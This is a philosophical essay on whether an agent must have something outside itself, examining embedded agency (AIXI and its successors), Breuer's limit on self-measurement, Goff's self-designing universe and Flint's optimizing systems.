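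The boundary is the weakest part of Abel and colleagues' case. The person and the person with the stick are two different candidates, so we should expect them to have different properties. In Biehl's terms they are two patterns, and we can ask whether each is an agent. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that a different boundary seems to give a different agent, but reply that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone. The other choices are a more serious problem, because they could change whether the same candidate counts as an agent.

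Biehl also makes choices of this kind. Whether a pattern is an entity depends on the entity set, and he calls his proposal for that set tentative. He hopes the choice will turn out not to be arbitrary, because a good definition should predict where agents arise. Abel and colleagues also ask how to select a frame and mention predictive power as a possible answer, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

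*Agency in Physics* (2020) starts from the whole physical world, in which laws link everything, and argues that we speak of an agent when our description ignores some of those links. A person pushing a piston can compress a gas, and so can wind driving a mass of air down a mountain. If our description leaves out whatever made the person push, the push looks free, and we call the person an agent. On this view, an agent must be part of a larger system, because otherwise there would be no links to ignore.

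*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues against Abel and colleagues that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it belongs to the perspective and can't be an objective feature of the system. The paper instead proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information from outside, with agency possible only in the highest class.

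Agency could depend on a frame of reference and still be objective, so the objection is too hasty. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, yet there is a fact about how fast a train moves relative to the track. Similarly, there could be a fact about whether a thermostat is an agent relative to a given boundary, set of variables and standard for goals. The further claim that nothing favours one frame over another would threaten objectivity. Abel and colleagues describe the choices as arbitrary, but they also treat finding good principles for making them as an open problem.

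Frame-dependence has only a limited effect on Biehl's condition. Abel and colleagues require a boundary that separates the agent from its surroundings, so a frame that put everything inside the boundary would fail their first condition. Two people with different frames may disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent, but neither can accept an agent with nothing outside it.

Strict containment is still partly relative to a frame, because it depends on the choice of variables. A pattern can be strictly contained under one description and fill the system under another that predicts the same behaviour, as with the permanently dead border in the Game of Life.

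## Agents modelled outside their world and agents modelled inside it

The thermostat and its room form one system, but each follows its own rule. Definition 64 allows this because it requires the agent to be one component of a system with other components, but does not specify where the agent's rule comes from.

A glider belongs to its grid in a stronger sense, because the Game of Life's one rule about cells produces both the glider and everything around it, with no separate rule for gliders. An agent is *embedded* in this way when it is made of the same stuff as its world and follows the same laws.

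Something can be contained in a universe without being embedded in it. In a Game of Life grid, for example, one cell could ignore the usual rule and follow a long private list of instructions instead. That cell is strictly contained, because the other cells are there at every step, but the law of the grid doesn't produce its behaviour. If the cell were an agent, the puzzle of how agents fit into a lawful universe would have the easy answer that a different law holds where the agent is. Biehl avoids this answer by looking for agents in universes whose laws are "equal basically everywhere". His multivariate Markov chains don't guarantee such laws, since each variable can have its own rule, but they include cellular automata, which do. So an agent in his setting is embedded because of the universe he puts it in, since Definition 64 alone doesn't rule out the privileged cell's position.

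Whether an agent is embedded also depends on which system we consider. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but they don't produce a chess program's moves, so the program is outside the game. It is still embedded in the computer that runs both the program and the board.

### AIXI and the worlds it considers

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that is a component of a joint system without being embedded in the worlds it reasons about. At each step it sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is dealing with. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and gives shorter programs more weight. In the version that *Embedded Agency* presents, it chooses its action at step k by this formula:

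> aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ over oₖrₖ of … max over aₘ of Σ over oₘrₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program for an environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that would output exactly the observations o and rewards r, given AIXI's actions. The rest of the formula adds up the rewards from now until the final step m, averages over what the environment might send back, and assumes that AIXI will also choose the best action at every later step.

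Suppose only two programs still fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and one 13 bits long. The shorter one gets 2³ = 8 times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. There is one step left, and AIXI can pull a left or a right lever. The left lever gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is the true one, and the right lever gives a reward of 5 if the longer one is. Otherwise the reward is 0. The expected rewards are 8/9 for the left lever and 5/9 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left lever. If the right lever's reward were 10 instead of 5, AIXI would pull that one.

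AIXI and its environment form one system. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe how an agent's policy π and an environment ν together induce a single probability distribution over histories. Writing e for an observation together with its reward, we can spell this out as:

> P(a₁e₁a₂e₂ …) = π(a₁) × ν(e₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁e₁) × ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) × …

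As in the perception-action loop, the agent and the environment each contribute one factor per step, although here each factor can depend on the whole history so far. Since there is an environment at every step, AIXI meets Biehl's condition. (His chains are finite, but a run of fixed length with finitely many possible actions and percepts fits into one, because AIXI's behaviour in such a run is just a finite table of responses.)

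AIXI considers only computable worlds, and it isn't embedded in any of them because no program can compute its actions in runs of every length. To weigh the programs for these worlds, AIXI would have to know which of them will eventually produce the right output, but no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever output anything more. If the laws of a computable world produced AIXI, we could compute its actions by running the program for that world and reading them off. So no computable world can produce AIXI and, for example, no finite arrangement of live cells in the Game of Life could be AIXI.

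This limits what can be guaranteed about AIXI's predictions. An agent that learns by Bayes' rule updates the weight of each hypothesis by multiplying it, so a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero. If the true environment starts with some weight, a condition known as a *grain of truth*, the agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that an environment containing a second AIXI is outside the class that AIXI considers. When two AIXIs interact, neither has this guarantee.

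Uncomputability does not account for all of this. Versions of AIXI with limits on time and memory could in principle run on a real computer, but Orseau and Ring (2012) observe in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that even such a version can't predict that people will update its source code. Its hypotheses describe only the environment beyond its inputs and outputs, which doesn't include its code. The same is true of every dualistic model, meaning one in which agent and environment are separate components that only exchange inputs and outputs.

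### Modelling a world that contains the modeller

*Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, a robot inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who wrote the essay, consider AIXI a good theory of agents like Alexei and think that nobody has a comparable theory for agents like Emmy.

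Emmy's position causes several problems, including what it means for her to choose when her choice is just another fact about the world. The problem most directly related to containment is how she can model her surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant reason that Emmy must be smaller than the environment that contains her, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. Her hypotheses then don't include the true world, and she loses the guarantees that come with a grain of truth.

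The step from "smaller" to "can't store a model" doesn't hold for every world. The rule of the Game of Life takes a few lines to write down, and "one glider on an otherwise empty grid" is a complete starting state. Someone who had both would have an exact model of a universe far bigger than the model. The model wouldn't have to leave out its owner either, because a program can contain instructions for reconstructing its own text. (This trick is called quining, and Demski and Garrabrant use it themselves in another example, where an agent and its universe are programs that refer to each other.)

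Such a model may still be of little use to someone inside the world, because calculating the thousandth step may well take more than a thousand steps of that same world. Most worlds are also less regular than this one. If each cell of a million-cell grid starts out live or dead at random, there is usually no description of the starting state much shorter than a million bits, which is too long for a modeller with a memory of a thousand cells. Demski and Garrabrant's conclusion therefore holds for worlds with a lot of irregular detail, which ours appears to be, but it depends on that detail as well as on the modeller being inside the world.

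Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* treats learning from inside the world as a distinct problem, in which an agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent.

### Letting the environment compute the agent

Orseau and Ring tried to define the best possible agent for such a universe. They began by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then read and overwrite both. They call such an agent *space-embedded*. A separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's code and returns the results instantly.

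An environment that can read an agent's code can treat it unfairly, for example by giving it no reward at any step and every other agent the full reward. Such an environment exists for every agent, so Orseau and Ring conclude that no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

They then removed the separate machine, so that the environment's own laws run the agent's code. The agent gets only as much memory and computing time as those laws provide. Orseau and Ring stress that running the agent and the environment on the same computer would not be enough, as the chess program and its board illustrate. They call the result *space-time-embedded*, and define its value as follows:

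> V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here πₜ is everything that makes up the agent at step t, including its code and memory, and ρ is the environment, which determines how likely each next version of the agent is. The function u scores what has happened so far, and the weights γₜ set how much each step counts. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among those up to a chosen length. The formula no longer includes actions and observations, because anything that passes between the agent and its surroundings is now part of how ρ changes the agent.

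Their example is a square of cells in the Game of Life containing a pattern they call the agent's heart. The score is 1 at every step when the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. The cells around the square can start in any state, so gliders may enter and destroy the heart. Suppose for simplicity that only three later steps count, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. One starting pattern always keeps its heart for two steps and loses it before the third, so its value is 0.75. Another loses its heart immediately in 10 per cent of surroundings, by weight, and never loses it in the rest. Its value is 0.9, so it is the better agent. With enough cells, the best pattern might have to learn about gliders and avoid them.

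V is calculated outside the world, and the agent doesn't need to know u or γ. Orseau and Ring therefore don't have to say how an agent should reason about itself. They compare the values of all starting programs, and the program with the highest value reasons about itself to whatever extent raises that value. But they rank candidates without saying which of them are agents, so their theory can't replace a definition like Biehl's. Using the theory also requires knowing ρ, and they admit that we know very little about it.

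They accept the consequence that made agents puzzling to Biehl: the agent's choices result from the environment's computations. If anyone makes a genuine choice, it is the programmers who write π₁, but the programmers are also part of the environment.

Embedding the agent this thoroughly under uniform laws doesn't ensure that anything remains outside it, so strict containment must be a separate requirement. Orseau and Ring expect the boundary between agent and surroundings to blur soon after they begin interacting, and they suggest treating πₜ as a window onto whichever part of the environment the score depends on. They explicitly allow this window to widen after the start until it covers the entire environment. An agent that grew this way would be a product of the universe's laws at every step, but it would fail Biehl's condition once it filled the universe, as the grower did in the three-cell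 example.

### Predicting a universe with oneself in it

Meulemans and colleagues stay closer to AIXI but replace its hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about *universes*. An environment determines how likely each percept is, given the agent's actions. A universe also determines how likely each of those actions is. The agent therefore predicts its own actions and treats them as evidence about the universe it is in.

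Suppose that an agent and another machine each press a left or a right button, and the agent can't see the other machine. The agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, both devices come from a factory whose products press left 90 per cent of the time. In the other, both come from a factory whose products press left 10 per cent of the time. Initially, the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to the other machine pressing left. Then the agent presses left. By Bayes' rule, the first factory now has a probability of 0.9, and the chance that the other machine presses left rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent had treated its action as a free choice, unrelated to which factory made the agent, its estimate would have stayed at 0.5.

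This changes the mathematics less than the word "universe" suggests. We can split any such universe into one factor for the agent's actions and one for the percepts, exactly as in the formula for AIXI's joint history, but here the agent's beliefs about the two factors can depend on each other. An earlier variant, Self-AIXI, by Catt and colleagues, also predicted its own actions, but it kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so Meulemans and colleagues count it as dualistic.

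Even an agent that predicts its own actions may have no hypothesis that describes it accurately. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a version of AIXI that predicts actions and percepts together, and set out to prove some of the failures commonly attributed to AIXI as a model of embedded agency. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this version's behaviour still falls outside its own hypothesis class, because the agent plans using its predictions, and this planning is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses.

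Adding the agent to the class may not solve the problem, because it changes the agent's predictions. The new predictions may change its best plan, which makes it a slightly different agent that may again be missing from the class. The class must already contain the agents that use it. One way to get this is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that use the device. Meulemans and colleagues show that this works for their agents too. They also propose an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use, and prove that such a predictor exists. With either construction, the agent's true universe can be among its hypotheses, and its predictions converge.

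AIXI failed to fit into its worlds because it was more powerful than anything in them. Orseau and Ring deal with the mismatch by giving the agent only what the world can compute. Meulemans and colleagues instead give the programs that make up the world access to the same extraordinary device as the agent. Agent and world are then made of the same stuff, which removes one part of the dualism. But Emmy's problem with size remains, because the new agent holds beliefs about every computable universe in full detail. This isn't a mistake, since its inventors offer the agent as an ideal standard, but it means the agent doesn't model one much smaller than its world.

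### What a part cannot tell about the whole

Being only part of a system limits what an agent can know about it. In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), the philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result covers classical and quantum systems, with or without randomness.

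For classical systems the reasoning is short:

1. Whatever an observer has found out is recorded in the observer's own state.
2. Suppose that two states of the whole system differ only outside the observer.
3. The observer is then in the same state in both, so its record is the same in both.
4. So the observer can't tell which of the two is the actual one.

The smallest interesting example is an observer that consists of one bit in a system of three. There are 8 states of the whole but only two possible records. In the table, each state lists the observer's bit, then the left outside bit, then the right one:

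| Observer's record | States of the whole that fit it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |

The observer can still learn something. Suppose the outside bits never change and the observer copies the left one. After one step, the observer's bit matches the left bit, so only 000, 001, 110 and 111 can occur. The right bit remains unknown because each value of the observer's bit is compatible with two of these states.

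The observer also can't check its own copying. In state 000 its record of the left bit is correct, and in state 010 it is wrong, but the record is 0 both times. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* makes a related argument that no observer can observe whether its own observation was perfect. A second observer could check the first. In the example, the right bit could do this if it became 1 whenever the other two bits agreed. But nothing in the right bit would show whether it was correct itself, so each added observer would need another to check it. Breuer derived a similar consequence for quantum physics, that observers can't measure EPR correlations between themselves and an outside system.

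Breuer's theorem depends on the observer being part of the system it observes. In a finite system, this leaves the observer with too few states to record every state of the whole, just as two records are too few for 8 states. On an infinite Game of Life grid, an observer that occupied the entire left half would have as many possible states as the whole grid, but two grids that differ only on the right would still leave it in the same state. The theorem is about the system's present state, so it leaves room for knowledge of the past. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so after ten steps the observer's state may hold information about how the nearest ten columns on the right looked at the start. Two present grids that differ only in those columns would still leave it in the same state.

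Strict containment isn't quite enough for the limit, because step 2 needs two possible states. If the only cells outside the observer are permanently dead, there is no such pair. A system of two bits that always agree has no such pair either, since its only states are 00 and 11 and one bit is enough to tell them apart. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem on the condition that the observer and the rest of the system are "nontrivial", which has to exclude cases like these. Alexei can likewise have complete knowledge of his game as long as his mental copy can't differ from it. If it could, he would be in the same state whether the copy was right or wrong.

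Under Biehl's account of perception, this limit is hard for an agent to avoid. An agent perceives only if its surroundings could be in two states that would affect it differently. Combining each of these states with the agent's current state gives the pair of states in step 2. So when an agent perceives a difference in its surroundings, its present state can't already contain that difference. An agent with nothing left to find out about the present could not perceive anything.

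How much an agent misses depends on how much is outside it. The glider on the 25-cell grid leaves out three cells, which can be live or dead in 2³ = 8 combinations. On a grid of a million cells, the number of combinations has about 300,000 digits. The theorem guarantees only that there are two states the observer can't tell apart.

The theorem's use for quantum systems is disputed. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* argues that one of Breuer's applications fails when the observer is entangled with what it measures, because the states he compares don't leave the observer in the same condition. This objection doesn't apply to Biehl's chains, which are classical.

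### Agents smaller than their world

Some reinforcement learning researchers start from the assumption that the agent is smaller than its world. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call this the *big world hypothesis*. Such an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed way of behaving, in which case it should keep adjusting to its current situation. For example, a delivery robot that can store a map of only one district does better to learn a new map each time it changes districts than to rely on one coarse map of the whole city.

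Researchers usually build this into their experiments by limiting the agent's storage, computing time or energy. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) wanted the limit to follow from the agent's place in the world. Their worlds are *universal*, meaning they can run any program, and *local*, meaning the same rule applies everywhere and each cell's next state depends on finitely many others. They give the Game of Life on an infinite grid as an example. Biehl's universes are similar but finite, so they can't run every program.

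In such a world, an agent is a finite collection of cells divided into inputs, outputs and an internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the internal cells depend only on the input cells over some number of steps, the agent is equivalent to one in the standard dualistic model, with a memory, a policy and an environment it only partly observes. So a dualistic description can correctly summarize an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant list the lack of well-defined input and output channels among the features of embedded agents, but this result gives a condition under which an embedded agent does have them. The condition isn't trivial. A glider, for instance, doesn't fit the scheme directly, because the scheme assigns the agent a fixed set of cells and a glider's cells keep changing.

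The agent is finite and the grid is not, so part of the grid is always outside the agent, however much it grows. The agent's capacity is also limited. Ten two-valued cells have 1,024 joint states, so an agent with ten internal cells and no outside help can't store and repeat every possible 11-bit message, of which there are 2,048. This second limit comes from being finite, so a finite agent outside its world would have it too. But an embedded agent can never become bigger than its world, no matter how much capacity it gains, whereas in a dualistic model one can keep enlarging the agent until it exceeds any given finite environment.

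To connect capacity with learning, Lewandowski and colleagues define a quantity called *interactivity*. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Then

> interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. It is high when the future is complicated but the past makes it predictable. The table compares three possible futures of an agent whose past consists of 1,000 random bits, with approximate values:

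| Future behaviour | K without the past | K given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 zeros | small | small | near 0 |
| 1,000 new random bits | 1,000 | 1,000 | near 0 |
| The past 1,000 bits again | 1,000 | small | near 1,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity bounds its maximum interactivity from above and below. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity (K) in general, so they use prediction error instead and measure how much better a predictor does if it keeps learning than if it stops. They then show that an agent that seeks interactivity in this sense has limited capacity and that, if it ever stops learning, it does worse than it could.

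Much of that last result comes from the choice of goal. If the predictor stops learning, the two errors are identical and the score is zero by definition. An agent with a different goal may have no reason to keep learning, however big its world is. A thermostat in an infinite universe can keep its room at 20 degrees without learning anything. The big world hypothesis is plausible for agents whose tasks are too varied for their capacity, but being part of a larger world is not enough to show that an agent is one of these.

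The experiments don't test the effect of a big world directly either. Lewandowski and colleagues used no external environment and had networks predict only their own future actions. Networks built only from linear layers sustained their interactivity, and reached higher levels when they were wider or, especially, deeper. Interactivity collapsed in networks that used ReLU, a common nonlinear component. The researchers argue that these agents are still constrained in the relevant way, because the score depends on internal parameters that the agent doesn't observe. If so, the constraint comes from part of the agent itself.

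## Whether the whole universe could be an agent

Breuer's limit on knowledge applies only to observers with something outside them, so it would not apply to an agent that was the whole universe. Definition 64 rules out such an agent, but philosophers and theologians have described beings that have nothing outside them and still seem to choose and act. These beings need not exist to count against Biehl's definition, because a definition covers possible cases as well as actual ones. A single coherent description of an agent with nothing outside it would be a counterexample.

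### Goff's universe

The philosopher Philip Goff thinks that the universe may have chosen some of its own laws. His argument in *Did the universe design itself?* (2018) runs roughly as follows:

1. Life is possible only if certain numbers in physics fall within very narrow ranges. The strong nuclear force, for example, has a value of 0.007. At 0.006 or less there would be nothing but hydrogen, and at 0.008 or more the hydrogen would have fused into heavier elements. Neither universe would have complex chemistry.
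2. Life has great objective value, so it would be an implausible fluke if the numbers allowed for it by chance.
3. The two usual explanations make false predictions. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would have made a world with far less suffering. If there were vast numbers of universes with different laws, a typical observer would see a much smaller region of order than we do.
4. The universe itself could have chosen the numbers if it is conscious, responds to reasons and foresees the results of its options.
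5. It costs less to add these capacities to something we already believe in than to add a God or countless other universes.
6. So the best explanation is that the universe chose.

Goff places the choice in the Planck epoch, the first 10⁻⁴³ seconds, about which physicists know very little. In his proposal, the laws of that period fixed the form of the later laws but left the values of some constants open. The universe can only do what the laws allow, so it has never been all-powerful, and Goff uses this limit to explain why bad things happen.

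*On Philip Goff's case for agentive cosmopsychism* (2024) calls two premises of Goff's argument dubious. *Consciousness and Fundamental Fine-Tuning* objects that a universe would need precise features of its own before it could fine-tune anything, and that Goff's theory leaves these unexplained. If the critics are right, we have no good reason to believe in Goff's universe. But that universe could still be possible, and only its possibility matters here.

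Goff's universe lacks the "strictly larger system" in Definition 64. On his view, people, planets and particles are all proper parts of the universe, so none of them is outside it. It also lacks perception in Biehl's sense, which requires influence from outside. Goff can do without both because he defines a conscious agent as something with "the capacity to recognise and respond to reasons or facts about value", with no mention of surroundings.

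One could reply that facts about value are outside the universe. If life would be good whatever the universe was like, then the fact that it is good is not part of the universe. But philosophers who believe in such facts usually think they could not have been different. In that case, the facts would give an agent nothing to perceive, like the permanently dead border in the Game of Life.

The clause about action fits Goff's universe badly too. Biehl's four conditions require another possible history in which things turn out differently. Goff argues that the simplest hypothesis is a universe that recognizes and responds to reasons flawlessly. If such a universe could start in only one way and one option was best, it was certain to take that option. No other history was possible, so by Biehl's conditions it did not act. Goff also suggests that the universe may have put matter into a mixture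 of many states, which later collapsed into one of them at random. Different outcomes would be different possible histories, so Biehl's conditions would count the random collapse as an action but not the deliberate choice. Biehl meant his conditions for entities that others might try to predict from outside, and this result suggests that they don't suit a universe that acts for reasons.

Goff later identified the fine-tuner instead with the universal wave function, the quantum state of everything. Mapping Ignorance's *Raiders of the lost purpose (3)* (2024) quotes the passage, in which he also says that "particles and the wave function are themselves rationally responsive material entities". This wording suggests that the particles are something besides the wave function. If they are, and if they already existed when the fine-tuner chose, then the fine-tuner was only part of the universe,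 and this later version may be compatible with Biehl's condition.

### A creator before creation

Goff remarks that we can make sense of a creator who exists before the universe and shapes its laws by bringing it into existence. Many religious believers think of God in this way. In the diagram, "A" marks the creator, "." marks something outside it, and "-" means that nothing is there:

```
step        1   2   3   4
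creator     A   A   A   A
world       -   -   .   .
```

The creator acts between steps 2 and 3. From step 3 on, it is part of a larger system made up of itself and the world. The whole history includes something besides the creator, so the creator meets the weaker condition that Biehl rejected. It fails strict containment at steps 1 and 2, including when it decides at step 2 to create the world.

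Biehl's chains can't represent this case directly, because they have the same components at every step. A modeller could include a variable for the world from the start and set it to "nothing" at steps 1 and 2, which would formally give the creator a remainder at every step. But we could add such a placeholder to any model, including Goff's universe, and everything would then meet the condition. A placeholder for something that doesn't exist can't count as part of "everything that exists" if that phrase is to mean anything.

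A defender of Biehl's condition could say that the creator becomes an agent only at step 3, once there is a world. But then no agent created the world, which is odd because creating it is the act that most clearly shows the creator to be an agent.

Some theologians hold that God is outside time. If so, there is no moment at which God exists alone, and a condition about every moment of an agent's existence doesn't apply to God. We could still ask whether God would have been an agent if God had chosen not to create anything. Answering yes means accepting an agent with nothing outside it, while answering no requires explaining how a being that wasn't an agent could have made that choice.

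The creator might also fail to be an agent because it might perceive nothing. As we saw earlier, an entity that has once filled a system without randomness never perceives anything afterwards, so by Biehl's definition a creator would never perceive a world that ran entirely on fixed laws. This agrees with the traditional idea that an all-knowing creator has no need to look. If the world contained chance events, or people whose free choices the creator had not settled, the creator could perceive them.

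### A mind with nothing but its own experience

If a mind were all that existed, it would have no body or surroundings, only a series of experiences. If it were composing a tune, it might imagine a phrase, find the last note wrong, and change it. The mind would then seem to have a goal, act on it, and notice the result.

The natural reply is that this mind has two parts, one that judges and one that contains the tune. Each part can be in two states:

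```
step          1         2            3            4         5
judgement     content   discontent   discontent   content   content
last note     wrong     wrong        right        right     right
```

This example has the same structure as the thermostat in the insulated room. The judging part becomes discontented one step after the note is wrong, and the note becomes right one step after the judging part is discontented. The note is outside the judging part and affects what that part does next, so the judging part perceives the note in Biehl's sense. A defender can therefore say that the judging part is the agent and is strictly contained in the mind.

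Someone applying Definition 64 would therefore still find a candidate agent in the solitary mind. But the whole mind was supposed to be the agent in this example, and the defender still has to explain why only the judging part is.

An agent can include what it acts on. When Anna scratches her arm, her brain and one hand do the work, and the arm is only scratched. We still say that Anna scratched her arm, and we count the arm as part of her. So the fact that one part of the mind acts on another isn't enough reason to exclude the second part from the agent.

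The reply also gives no obvious point at which to stop dividing the agent. The judging part might contain one part that compares notes and another that reacts to the comparison. If the acting part is always the real agent, the agent shrinks with every division until only one variable is left. A defender could stop once the agent has something outside it, but the only reason to stop there would be that agents need an outside. To that extent, the reply assumes what it was meant to show.

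Dividing the mind by time doesn't help either. The mind at step 2 acts on the mind at step 3, but the later stage doesn't exist yet at step 2, so it can't be outside the mind at that step. Biehl excluded this case, describing it as "larger only in the temporal domain."

The reply would contradict Goff's own theory of the universe. Goff holds that facts about the parts of the universe depend on facts about the whole, so the whole makes the choice, and no part makes it on the whole's behalf. A defender can reject this theory of parts and wholes, but needs a separate argument against it.

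A defender could instead say that these beings are agents in a different sense of the word. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas similarly held that words such as "good" apply to God and to people in related but not identical senses. Ordinary language gives this view only limited support. "Anna and the creator both acted for a reason" would sound like a pun if "acted" had two unrelated meanings, and it doesn't sound like one.

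The reply makes more sense as a restriction of the subject. Biehl wants a definition that predicts where agents appear in a beaker or a simulation, and nobody will find a creator or a solitary mind there. He can leave such beings aside, as a biologist defining "animal" can leave aside angels. But his condition then covers only the agents that interest researchers in artificial life. He would also have to limit his claim that the prevalent concept of an agent already includes this condition, because many people who use that concept also apply it to God.

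### Perceiving and regulating oneself

An agent with nothing outside it might perceive itself instead. Goff tentatively suggests that the universe directly grasps its own power to act. Grasping a power means grasping what it could bring about, so the universe would know every state it could produce next. It would also know which powers it would have in each of those states, and so on into the future.

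Unlike ordinary perception, self-perception of this kind can't be wrong. A thermometer can show 15 degrees in a room at 20 degrees because the reading and the temperature are two different things. If the universe's awareness of its present state is simply that state, the two can't differ, and it is hard to say what the awareness adds. If the awareness is a separate record, it occupies one part of the universe and describes the others, so this is again one part perceiving another. This argument won't persuade philosophers who think that being in pain and being aware of the pain are the same thing, because they don't accept that awareness has to be fallible.

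Memory is a better candidate. The mind that composes tunes can misremember at step 5 how the phrase sounded at step 1. The memory then differs from the phrase it records, and nothing has to exist outside the mind at either step. But memory can only preserve what was already in the mind, and a mind with nothing outside it gets no new information except from chance events.

A system can regulate itself without anything outside it, as the self-balancing system with 100 variables did. One theory of optimization starts from self-contained systems like this.

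### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defined an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve from a large set of states, its *basin of attraction*, towards a much smaller set of *target configurations*, and continues to do so despite disturbances. He considered the system as a whole rather than looking for an agent or engine that does the optimizing.

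One of his examples is a computer that calculates the square root of 2. The program starts with a guess x and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)²:

> new x = x − s × 4x(x² − 2)

Here s sets the size of each move. Flint points out that someone can overwrite the guess while the program is running, and the program will still find the answer. The table shows this for s = 0.05, a larger value than the one Flint uses, so that the program needs fewer steps. In the second run, someone changes the guess to 0.5 at step 3:

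| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.334 | 1.393 | 1.410 | 1.413 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Disturbed | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.334 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.883 | 1.099 | 1.370 | 1.414 |

(Flint says that the first guess can be any number, but that is too strong. A guess of 0 never moves, and a guess of −1 leads to −1.414.)

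Flint also describes a tree that keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is the engine and the vase is the object, but the tree has no such division. Its DNA can't do anything without the rest of the cell, and the cells depend on the whole tree for water and energy. This is a further difficulty for the reply by division, since some wholes move toward a target without having one part that steers another.

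None of this makes Flint's optimizing systems agents. He counts the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. Biehl counts all living organisms as agents, but his agent would be the tree itself, while Flint's system also includes the soil and the air. An optimizing system contains both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it optimizes, so it corresponds to Biehl's larger system. The two accounts conflict only if someone calls the entire optimizing system an agent.

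### Where the disturbances come from

In Flint's examples, the disturbances come from outside the system. Someone overwrites the guess with a debugger, pushes the ball or saws off the branch. Even the sealed chamber is disturbed from outside when he imagines "dropping in at night" to remove some walls. If a system has to undergo such disturbances to count as optimizing, something must exist outside it, at least while they happen.

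But the definition doesn't need any disturbance to happen. A review posted with the essay calls the clause about disturbances redundant, because a system that reaches its target from everywhere in the basin will also reach it after a push that leaves it in the basin. This holds exactly in a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the present one. The disturbed run in the table continues from step 3 just as a new run starting at 0.5 would. So "despite disturbances" can mean "from other starting points", and comparing starting points doesn't require anything outside the system. Disturbances can also come from within, for example if a storm in the chamber blows down a wall or if the laws are partly random.

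Flint concludes that the whole universe isn't an optimizing system, or is only an extremely weak one, because nearly all its possible configurations are already at or close to the state of maximum disorder it is heading for. The target is therefore hardly smaller than the basin. His reasoning doesn't depend on the universe having nothing outside it.

The self-balancing system is a weak optimizing system for the same reason. It tends to keep about half of its 100 variables at 1, but about 96 per cent of the possible settings already have between 40 and 60 variables at 1. Suppose the controller instead switches to 0 only when more than 90 of the others are 1. Starting with all of them at 0, the system takes about 230 steps to reach 90, then stays close to it. Fewer than one in a trillion of the possible settings have between 85 and 95 variables at 1. This system is a strong optimizer by Flint's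 standard, and it could be an entire universe.

It could not be an entire universe with reversible laws. Laws are reversible if two different states never lead to the same next state. Suppose a universe consists of two bits, a left one and a right one, and the target is for the left bit to be 0. The right bit starts at 0. The table compares two laws:

| Start (left, right) | Set the left bit to 0 | Swap the two bits |
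|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Both laws reach the target from both starts. The first merges two states into one, so it isn't reversible. The second is reversible, and it sets the left bit to 0 only by moving the difference to the right bit. In general, reversible laws can't map a set of complete states to a smaller set. The Game of Life isn't reversible, because an empty grid and a grid with a single live cell both lead to an empty grid. The fundamental laws of our universe appear to be reversible, at least if we set aside quantum measurement.

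So if people in a sealed chamber build the same house from many different starting states, the differences between those states must still exist somewhere, mostly in how the molecules of the air and the materials are moving. The target looks small because Flint counts arrangements of atoms and leaves out their motion. A defender of Biehl's condition can therefore argue, without begging the question, that in a universe like ours nothing can reliably reach a small target unless something besides the target absorbs the differences. But the argument doesn't show that whatever absorbs them lies outside the agent, because a whole could include both the target and what absorbs the differences, as the chamber does.

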